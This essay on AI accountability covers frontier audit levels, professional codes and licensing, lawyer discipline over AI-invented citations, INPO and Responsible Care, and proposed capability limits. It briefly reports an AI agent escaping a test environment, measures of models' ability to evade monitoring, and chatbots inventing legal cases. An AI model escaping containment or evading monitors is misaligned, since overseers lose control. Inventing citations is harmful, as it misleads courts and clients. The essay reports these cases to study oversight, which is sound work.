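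Brundage now leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that wants independent audits to become normal for frontier developers. With researchers from many other organisations, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define such an audit as one that verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and compares its systems and practices with relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell a quick look from a thorough investigation:

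- Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. Auditors do some testing of their own but have limited access. Fortune (2026) compares it to the outside evaluations that AI companies already allow.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information, so that they depend less on the company's statements, and extends the audit from single systems to the company as a whole.
- Level 3 continues in the same direction, with deeper access and a more serious effort to rule out deception by the company.
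- Level 4 is continuous verification designed to withstand deception. It would be "treaty-grade", meaning strong enough for countries to rely on in an international agreement.

The levels distinguish between kinds of work that could all be called an "audit", from METR's reading of a single internal report to months of work inside a company. They also make it harder for a developer to present a Level 1 check as an answer to a Level 4 question. But a level describes only how thoroughly the auditors looked and how much they could see, so a company could pass a demanding audit of weak claims. The levels also don't supply the agreed standards that Cotra thinks the field still lacks.

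Each level also requires more expertise from auditors. At the higher levels, they need to understand frontier models about as well as the developers do, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers. The Decoder reports that AVERI itself has received donations from employees of leading AI companies, which Brundage takes as a sign that insiders want more accountability. METR's employee-like access to Anthropic seems to go beyond Level 1, since the team can directly see much of what earlier reviewers had to take from the company's documents. But Anthropic chose to grant that access, and it still decides which evidence the public may read.

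## What can professional bodies enforce?

Patients can't judge a surgeon's skill for themselves, just as a hospital can't judge a sepsis program by looking at it, so they rely on the medical profession. Surgeons have to pass examinations set by other doctors, and they can lose their licence if they harm patients through carelessness. A professional body is an organisation of practitioners that sets standards for entry and conduct and may discipline its members. Computing has had such bodies for decades, and in principle they could vouch for the people who build, audit or use AI.

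### How a profession makes its members trustworthy

An established profession controls who may enter it, usually through a qualification and a licence. Its members owe a duty to their clients or the public, and they must put that duty ahead of their own interests and sometimes their employer's. A code sets out what the duty requires, and a disciplinary panel can strike off members who break the code.

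These features depend on one another. Striking someone off is a serious threat only if non-members are not allowed to practise. Otherwise, the person loses their membership but can keep working. The panel needs a code to judge conduct against, and the duty to the client covers situations that nobody foresaw when writing the code.

Medicine took a long time to get this far. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) recounts that the American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was paternalistic, and that respect for patients' own choices came later. Disasters prompted several of the changes. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners. The Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Judges wrote the Nuremberg Code and a commission created by Congress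 wrote the Belmont Report, so even medicine is weak evidence that a profession can correct itself without outside pressure.

### What AI development lacks

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published principles for ethical AI, and many resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt doubted they would have a similar effect. He argued that AI development lacked four things that help doctors act on their principles: shared aims, a professional history, proven methods, and legal and professional accountability.

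Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better. The company behind a hiring program serves the employers who buy it and owes nothing comparable to the applicants it rejects. Hospitals also have budgets to meet, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from putting those budgets ahead of patients. His point that AI developers don't share an aim with the people their systems affect still holds in 2026, though it may be less of an obstacle to making AI development a profession than he thought. Lawyers don't share an aim with the other side in a case, yet law is a profession, partly because lawyers owe duties to the court as well as to their clients. AI developers could owe a similar duty to people outside the company, but at present they don't.

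AI also still lacks a professional history. Its developers come from many disciplines with different habits and obligations, and Mittelstadt found computing's professional codes short and theoretical compared with medicine's detailed code. AI has had many failures since his paper, including the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Medicine learned from its failures by turning them into specific duties, but no body of AI developers has the authority to impose such duties.

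Proven methods are less scarce than they were. In 2019 Mittelstadt found no tested way to turn a word like "fairness" into requirements for commercial software. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists standards for performance testing, bias audits, risk assessment and AI cybersecurity, although many are new and not yet widely used. But people who use the same standard for measuring bias can still disagree about which kind of bias matters most, and Mittelstadt thought the word "fairness" hid that disagreement.

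Companies now have legal duties under the EU's AI Act and local rules like New York's hiring law, but accountability has changed much less for individuals. A negligent doctor can lose their licence and with it their livelihood, whereas a developer generally doesn't need a licence to work.

### Whether a code changes developers' decisions

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest bodies for computing professionals, intends its code of ethics to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects those decisions.

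Researchers recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 US professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 brief descriptions of dilemmas and, for each one, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one, a developer could copy data onto a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office.

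Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any of the vignettes. In one vignette, which resembled Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. The researchers could check whether the students had opened the full code or spent time on the page, and excluding the two who had done neither did not change the results.

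With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It measured what people said they would do at an imaginary company where nobody enforced the ACM code, and it gave them only two options, fewer than real developers have. The control group had just read about the company's strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether the code adds anything to a general reminder to behave well.

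Enforcement seems to matter a good deal. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that may explain the difference. It found that merely having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes had an effect where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

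None of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the experiment had chosen to write the cheating software. This comparison was neither planned nor randomised, and students who follow the news may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, it suggests that teaching developers about real cases could do more than giving them a list of principles.

### Bodies for people who build AI

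The ACM adopted its code in 1972 and updated it in 2018 for the first time in 26 years. It also shares the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* with the computer society of the IEEE, a large association of engineers. According to the preamble to the short version of that shared code, aspirations without details "can become high sounding but empty", so the full version adds specific clauses.

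The ACM and the IEEE have little power to enforce their codes. As Mittelstadt points out, they can only expel a member, who may then carry on working as before. Many developers never join. In the 2018 experiment, only 51 of the 105 professionals had heard of the ACM, and 39 knew it had a code.

Voluntary certificates are the other tool. The IEEE's CertifAIEd programme assesses AI products against ethical criteria and certifies individuals. BCS, the British professional body for computing, sets examinations in AI and awards the title of Chartered IT Professional. Certificates for individuals can show an employer that someone has studied the subject, but they are little evidence of the quality of a sepsis program that the person later helps to build, since a well-trained developer can still work from bad data or to an impossible deadline.

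### Credentials for AI auditors

Auditing is a more promising place to start a profession, because auditors all do a similar job and their independence is part of what they sell. The UK government took this view in its September 2025 roadmap. It counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, employing an estimated 12,500 people, but considered the quality of their work unclear. Certificates for AI assurance skills already existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

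The government considered three ways to improve quality. It could support certificates or registration for individual practitioners, certify the processes they use (such as a bias audit), or accredit whole firms. It chose to start with individuals. Best practice was still changing, so a certified process might soon be out of date, or might suggest that experts agreed when they did not. Certification can also be expensive and slow, taking an average of six months to a year under a comparable scheme for cybersecurity products. Accrediting firms would have required general criteria for a market whose services differ widely.

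The roadmap said a regulated profession might be premature. Instead, it promised a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills auditors need and work out what information they need from clients. An £11 million fund would pay for new assurance methods. A certificate or register could come later, perhaps beginning with auditors.

The consortium, which BCS leads for an initial period of one year, had started work by June 2026. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, among its founding members. techUK acknowledged in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that the field still had no agreed list of competencies and no professional body to uphold standards. As of December 2026, the UK has a plan for an AI auditing profession, but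 no auditor can yet be struck off.

A voluntary code is a weak first step if codes work only when someone enforces them. Industry is also closely involved, since techUK, a trade association whose members build, buy and deploy AI, leads the advisory group. BCS had called for a register of AI assurance professionals before it was chosen to lead, and may well hope to run one. A register could still be a good idea, but these interests are a reason to have someone else check whether the entry standard is high enough.

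Even a strict register would not remove the auditor's main conflict of interest, because the client would still choose and pay the auditor. Gujarat's environmental auditors worked under that arrangement and filed false reports despite having the required qualifications. Professional standards deal mainly with incompetence, so they can't replace the changes that made Gujarat's auditors more honest.

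Other bodies are moving into the same work. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, introduced a certificate in AI auditing in 2025 for people who already hold a recognised qualification. Accountants can use an existing international standard, ISAE 3000, for assurance on matters other than financial accounts. They also belong to bodies that can discipline them, which most AI auditors do not. But *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, notes that questions remain about what good AI assurance looks like. Until those are settled, a disciplinary panel would find it hard to punish an accountant's bad work. UKAS has been accrediting firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Like TÜV's certificate for PIP, this certification covers a company's procedures and not its products.

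In the United States, some auditors have formed the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. One founding member is the chief executive of BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits and courses. *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025) describes the company's support for AB 1405, a bill that would require some auditors to enrol with the state. According to Citizen Portal's automated summary of a 2025 hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that there were no professional frameworks for judging auditors' quality, so a register could include bad auditors. The objection is fair, but it is circular if nobody will build such frameworks until there is a register.

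### Discipline for lawyers who use AI

Lawyers and doctors who use AI already belong to professions that can bar them from practising. The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US organisation of lawyers, applied existing duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Lawyers must understand the limits of their tools, protect clients' confidential information, and charge only for the time they actually spend. They remain responsible for whatever they file in court, and how carefully they must check the output depends on the tool and the task. The opinion also requires managers to set clear policies for their firms.

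State courts license lawyers and enforce the rules of conduct, most of which follow the American Bar Association's model. The ABA itself can't suspend anyone, and its opinions are only advice. The profession's power therefore comes from the state, even though lawyers write much of the guidance and bring many of the complaints.

The best-known offence is citing cases that an AI system invented. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material in legal filings. It contained 2,334 decisions from around the world by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

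Many of these cases ended in a warning. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells US legal data, counted the American entries in October and found 587 that involved lawyers. The database recorded a professional sanction in 116 of them, about one in five. In the 158 cases involving a sum of money, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. Some of these sums included the other side's legal fees.

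Suspensions are becoming more common, or at least easier to find. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four cases that did not exist. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), a federal court had asked for copies of the cases, and the lawyer sent 1,395 pages of other case law. She didn't admit that she couldn't find the four cases until the judge questioned her. The federal court imposed a $7,500 penalty, none of which she had paid by her disciplinary hearing. A local bar association brought the complaint that led to her suspension. She had also neglected clients, including a couple who won $625,000 from her for malpractice, so the case doesn't show how she would have been disciplined for the invented citations alone.

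Because lawyers are licensed, a penalty in one court can also extend to others, which does not happen when the ACM expels a member. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended a lawyer for six months over a brief with invented material and false statements about using AI. The Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026) then extended the suspension to the immigration courts.

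Courts seem to punish dishonesty more severely than the original mistake. What may be the first suspension in Canada partly over a lawyer's use of AI also involved a lie about ChatGPT (Mach, 2026, *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license after finding she lied*). A US appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 said it would probably have imposed a smaller penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. But repeatedly failing to check AI-generated citations can be enough for a severe penalty. A UK tribunal banned a foreign lawyer for this (Dino, 2026, *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*).

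It is less clear that discipline has made lawyers more careful. US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, well after the widely reported fine in *Mata*. Lawyers were also using AI much more, so the rate per filing may have fallen. Worldwide, Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline he attributes mostly to better AI tools.

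Some of that decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The database had 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Judging by the later figures, it now has about 940 from before 2026, so he must have added over 200 of them after the year ended. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would be one way to test the effect of discipline, since both groups use many of the same tools but only lawyers have a licence to lose. If discipline works, the number of cases involving lawyers should fall faster.

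Professional bodies also have no power over people who represent themselves, though a court can reject their arguments or fine them. These people account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries. In the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) puts 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in this group and 18% in the group involving lawyers.

A lawyer who signs a filing also cannot pass responsibility for it to a company that sells legal software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading AI tools for legal research. Those tools have probably improved since, but lawyers' responsibility for any errors gives law firms a reason to demand more reliable products. Disciplining users could therefore put indirect pressure on developers.

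Doctors face similar discipline, but their mistakes with AI are harder to judge. When a lawyer cites a case that AI invented, the other side can easily discover that it doesn't exist. But a doctor who follows a bad AI recommendation may have made a choice that seemed reasonable at the time. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions often misled even very experienced radiologists. A medical board could hardly call a radiologist negligent for an error that many experienced colleagues would also have made.

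### Should AI engineers need a licence?

Mittelstadt calls it a "regulatory oddity" that states license doctors and lawyers but not the people who build systems to support or replace them. Medicine's risks remain when a program takes over part of a doctor's work, and the program's developers may now be the ones whose mistakes hurt patients. If developers needed a licence, they could lose it over such mistakes. Licensing could also help developers who want to refuse improper instructions. Volkswagen's engineers told their managers they objected to the emissions-cheating software but did not report it to the authorities. If they had been licensed and had a duty to report it, staying silent would have put their careers at risk.

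It is hard to decide who needs the licence. A sepsis program may depend on doctors who label patient records, statisticians who choose the model, programmers who write the software and hospital staff who set the threshold for an alert. A broad definition would cover much of the workforce in computing and beyond, while a company could avoid a narrow one by changing job titles. AI agents that write software make this harder, because they do some of the work and can't hold a licence. Mittelstadt suggests starting with developers of high-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. That would make the problem smaller, but someone would still have to decide which team members count as developers.

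Licensing would also keep some people out, because examinations and years of required experience are harder for a self-taught programmer or a volunteer on a free software project than for a large company's employees. That is justified if the examination keeps out dangerous incompetence, as it does in surgery. But examiners need to know what competent work looks like, and the UK government thought it might be too early for a regulated body even for AI auditors, whose job is easier to define. AI also changes so fast that an examination would soon test outdated knowledge.

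Employers' control over the work is probably a more serious objection. A surgeon makes many decisions personally, while an AI developer usually contributes to a product that managers design, fund and release. Mittelstadt notes that problems can rarely be traced to one person, and that people who speak up often face serious consequences. If one licensed engineer refuses to do something, the company can give the task to another. Mittelstadt therefore recommends a shift from professional ethics to the ethics of organisations. This is slightly at odds with his support for licences, although a state could both regulate companies and license some of their staff.

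The companies might also end up controlling the licensing body. Shneiderman cites sceptics who fear this of professional organisations in general. The danger would be greater for frontier AI, because most of the people qualified to write the examination work for a few developers. Those developers could set requirements that their own staff already meet and smaller competitors do not. Members from outside the industry could resist this if they understood the technology well enough to argue.

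A more limited scheme could avoid some of these problems. The law could require a licensed engineer to approve each high-risk system before its release, as many places do for the design of bridges. Everyone else on the team could work without a licence, and it would be clear who was responsible for the decision. The approval would be useful only if the engineer could safely refuse it. Boeing's representatives acted for the aviation regulator but depended on Boeing for their jobs, and many felt undue pressure. A licensed AI engineer would need legal protection against dismissal and direct access to a regulator, and the company must not be able to release the system without the engineer's signature.

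## Can the AI industry supervise itself?

Managers, not individual engineers, usually decide when to release a model, so another option is for AI companies to supervise one another. In industry supervision, companies set common rules and check whether each of them follows those rules. Sometimes a regulator can punish companies that don't, and sometimes the companies have to enforce the rules without a regulator's help.

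### Why companies want rules and then break them

People often can't tell one company in a dangerous industry from another, so a single accident can bring lost sales and stricter laws for all of them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often bears the costs of failing to control itself. According to Jennifer Nash, who has studied environmental codes, trade associations imposed them only in industries that the public thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

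But shared costs also give each company a reason to cheat. Suppose an industry has ten companies, and proper safety work costs each of them $30 million a year. Each company that does this work reduces the industry's expected losses by $100 million, spread equally, so every company gains $10 million. If all ten do it, each pays $30 million and gains $100 million. But any one of them could save $30 million by skipping the work and lose only $10 million, whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, nobody does the work. Economists call this free riding. A penalty of more than $20 million would stop it, as long as someone reliably caught the cheats.

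The number of companies matters too. If only three companies shared the $100 million, each would gain about $33 million from its own safety work, so the work would be worth doing even without a penalty. This is mildly encouraging for frontier AI, which has few developers. However, a developer that skips safety work may release its model sooner and take customers from its rivals, which would make cheating more profitable than in the example.

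### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had warned the operators in Pennsylvania. Later in 1979 the US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants.

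Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other utilities spends about two weeks at each plant. The team watches people work, compares their work with INPO's written standards, and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but the chief executives hear how everyone's plants did at a yearly meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls the arrangement unusual because the utilities oversee INPO but also gave it ample authority to press individual members to change.

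Besides embarrassing people, INPO can suspend a member, complain to the member's board, or give a plant a bad grade, which can raise its insurance premiums. It can also go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, which can shut a plant down. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after operators were found asleep on duty. INPO then sent the plant's owner a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. Pressure from other utilities seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

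No US commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. Plants have also become more reliable, with output rising from less than 60% of the maximum possible around 1980 to about 90% two decades later. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to INPO, because every nuclear utility belongs to it, which leaves no non-members to compare, and the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade body, NEI, lists the utilities, the NRC and INPO among the causes of two decades of improvement. The blogger Jack Devanney considers INPO far more effective than the NRC, but even he thinks plants ran more in the 1980s largely because demand for electricity caught up with an oversupply.

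INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. New reactor companies are also a test for INPO, since many have never worked with it. Jeff Place of INPO said in ANS's interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that some of these companies had joined INPO's supplier programme, and that a committee was considering how INPO might change to suit newcomers.

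### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The US chemical industry tried a gentler approach. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, made its roughly 180 members adopt a programme called Responsible Care, whose six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required each company to work on reducing its pollution, for example, but let it choose how much and by what means.

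Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

Some scholars expected this to work anyway, because companies would shame the laggards, adopt new values and learn from one another. To test this, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using US government records of toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business.

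Members polluted more than non-members even before they joined. The companies with the most to hide may have had the most to gain from joining, as with the websites that bought TRUSTe's seal, though King and Lenox also suggest that members may simply have reported their emissions more fully. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to join, presumably because the industry's bad reputation hurt them most.

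Members also improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the statistical models they improved significantly more slowly. This difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test was weak because few companies joined or left during the period. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The association could truthfully have advertised this, but the data provide no evidence that membership contributed to it.

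The study measured only emissions, so members may have done better at something else, such as preparing for accidents. The programme has also changed since then, and now requires third-party audits, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Members | A few dozen utilities that competed little | About 180 companies, many of them competitors |
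| Who checked | Visiting teams, including staff from other utilities | Each company assessed itself |
| What happened to poor performers | Embarrassment, higher insurance costs, a possible report to the regulator | Offers of help; expulsion only on paper |
| Regulator behind the scheme | The NRC could close a plant | None enforced the codes |

King and Lenox suspect that the penalties made the difference, and that "informed outsiders" may need to impose them. INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and the NRC then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. But the two industries differed in too many ways for a comparison to prove that penalties were the cause. INPO's members, for example, had less reason to cheat, since a utility with a local monopoly does not lose customers to a less careful rival.

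### What AI companies have agreed so far

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum publishes technical reports on safety practices, funds research, and helps its members share information about weaknesses and threats. Sharing this information resembles the part of INPO's work that might have prevented Three Mile Island. But the forum does not send inspectors to its members, grade them or punish them.

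Developers have also made public promises. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to test their models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that describe which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits that each company set for itself.

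These frameworks are more specific than a list of principles, and outsiders can check a company's conduct against them. But each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable, but if every company reserves the same right, the least careful one could lead the others to lower their standards.

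An organisation can have an outside certifier check it against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its work on AI. It requires the organisation to assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, train its staff, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The certifier checks the documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that people follow the procedures. The certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter checks every year.

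The certificate covers that management system, and its stated scope may include only some of the company's products or offices. It does not certify how any model behaves, and the standard sets no minimum accuracy, no maximum rate of harmful answers and no safety test that a model must pass. A company can therefore hold the certificate while selling a bad product, as PIP did with TÜV's approval. The Responsible Care codes had the same gap, although outside auditors at least check compliance with ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, does include tests of how they behave.

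### The proposal for shared capability limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed something closer to a common rule. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of limits and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

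The proposal recognises the problem of free riding and calls for shared rules so that careful developers don't fall behind. According to the proposal, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

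They do suggest a measure, perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. A language model first learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text, called a token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions, which have usually come with greater abilities.

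Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate, but gave three reasons why loss by itself would be a poor limit.

Most importantly, a limit on loss ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

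Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives tokens containing that letter a probability of zero and −ln 0 is infinite. Anyone would notice that trick, but subtler ones may exist, so auditors would have to read the training code and data.

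Finally, a limit on the first stage would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic already publishes some figures of this sort in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These measures are harder to reduce to a single number, and so harder to turn into a limit that everyone interprets the same way.

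Larsen and colleagues still think that a limit on perplexity would be better than none, if a reasonable third party judged whether companies kept to it. They expect obvious cheating to come to light, after which the rule could be improved. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If one company then broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, progress could catch up very quickly.

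Settling the dispute about measures seems easier than deciding who should enforce the limit. Even with a perfect measure, developers would be in the same position as the chemical companies in the 1990s if each reported its own figures and nobody could punish a false report.

### The antitrust problem

Competition law makes it risky for companies to enforce such rules on one another. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products could be one. King and Lenox mention that antitrust rules often limit the penalties an industry's members can impose on one another, which is partly why Responsible Care had so few.

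Competitors can't always defend an agreement under antitrust law by saying that it was meant to improve safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The court replied that companies and professionals can't justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because competition makes them careless would be making a similar argument.

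On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. They will have to prove that an agreement existed, and several executives can hold the same opinion without one. An agreement would be much easier to prove if the companies signed a set of capability limits.

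Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

An exemption would be risky because companies could use safety talks to discuss prices or release dates, and a limit set just above the leaders' current models would protect them from being overtaken. Guidance could separate fairly safe conduct, such as warning a rival about a dangerous flaw, from riskier conduct, such as agreeing when to release a model. But it would only show companies how regulators are likely to act. Private customers could still sue, as the chatbot subscribers did.

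Each developer could instead adopt the same limit independently, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea. That is legally safer, but a developer that promises nothing to its rivals can drop the limit as soon as one of them pulls ahead. A limit set by law would avoid both problems, because companies would need no agreement with one another and a regulator could punish any that broke the limit.

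## What do government regulators check?

A government regulator has powers that trade associations and professional bodies usually lack. It can keep a product off the market, fine a company that breaks the rules, and compel a company to hand over information. But it does not necessarily examine every product. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a company that sells a hiring program normally does its own assessment of the program.

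### A hiring program under the EU AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The Act bans some uses of AI and places detailed requirements on others, which it classes as high-risk. Suppose a company wants to sell employers a program that scores job applicants' CVs. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, shows the steps the company must take:

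1. It decides whether the program is high-risk. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A company can argue that its program poses no significant risk, perhaps because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But this exemption never covers a program that profiles people, and scoring applicants almost certainly counts as profiling.
2. It reduces the program's risks, uses suitable data, keeps records and makes sure that people can oversee the program. It must also test the program against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand.
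3. It assesses whether the program meets the Act's requirements.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the program in an EU database.
5. It monitors the program after sale, and assesses it again after any substantial change that the first assessment did not foresee.

In the third step, the company declares "on its sole responsibility" that the program complies, without involving an outside body. This comes from INNOQ's *Annex VI*, which reproduces the relevant part of the Act.

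The Act's requirements are broad. For instance, training data must be "sufficiently representative", but the Act gives no figure. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks European standards organisations to write them and publishes references to those it accepts. A company that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply. If a standard is poor, both regulators and buyers could therefore wrongly believe that a product meets the Act's requirements.

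The CE mark on the hiring program means that the company claims to have met the requirements, whether or not an outsider agreed. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, so an employer can check for outside involvement by looking for the number. Few job applicants would know to do this, even if they saw the mark.

This arrangement resembles a tax return, which people fill in themselves and the authorities may later audit. National authorities can demand the company's documents, evaluate a suspicious program and have it withdrawn. The company can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and a separate fine for giving misleading information. Anyone can complain to the authorities, and a rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the program's role in the decision. These measures could keep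 companies honest if authorities check often enough, which they did not do under New York's hiring law.

The Commission can later require hiring programs to be assessed by notified bodies too. It must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough staff to take on the work.

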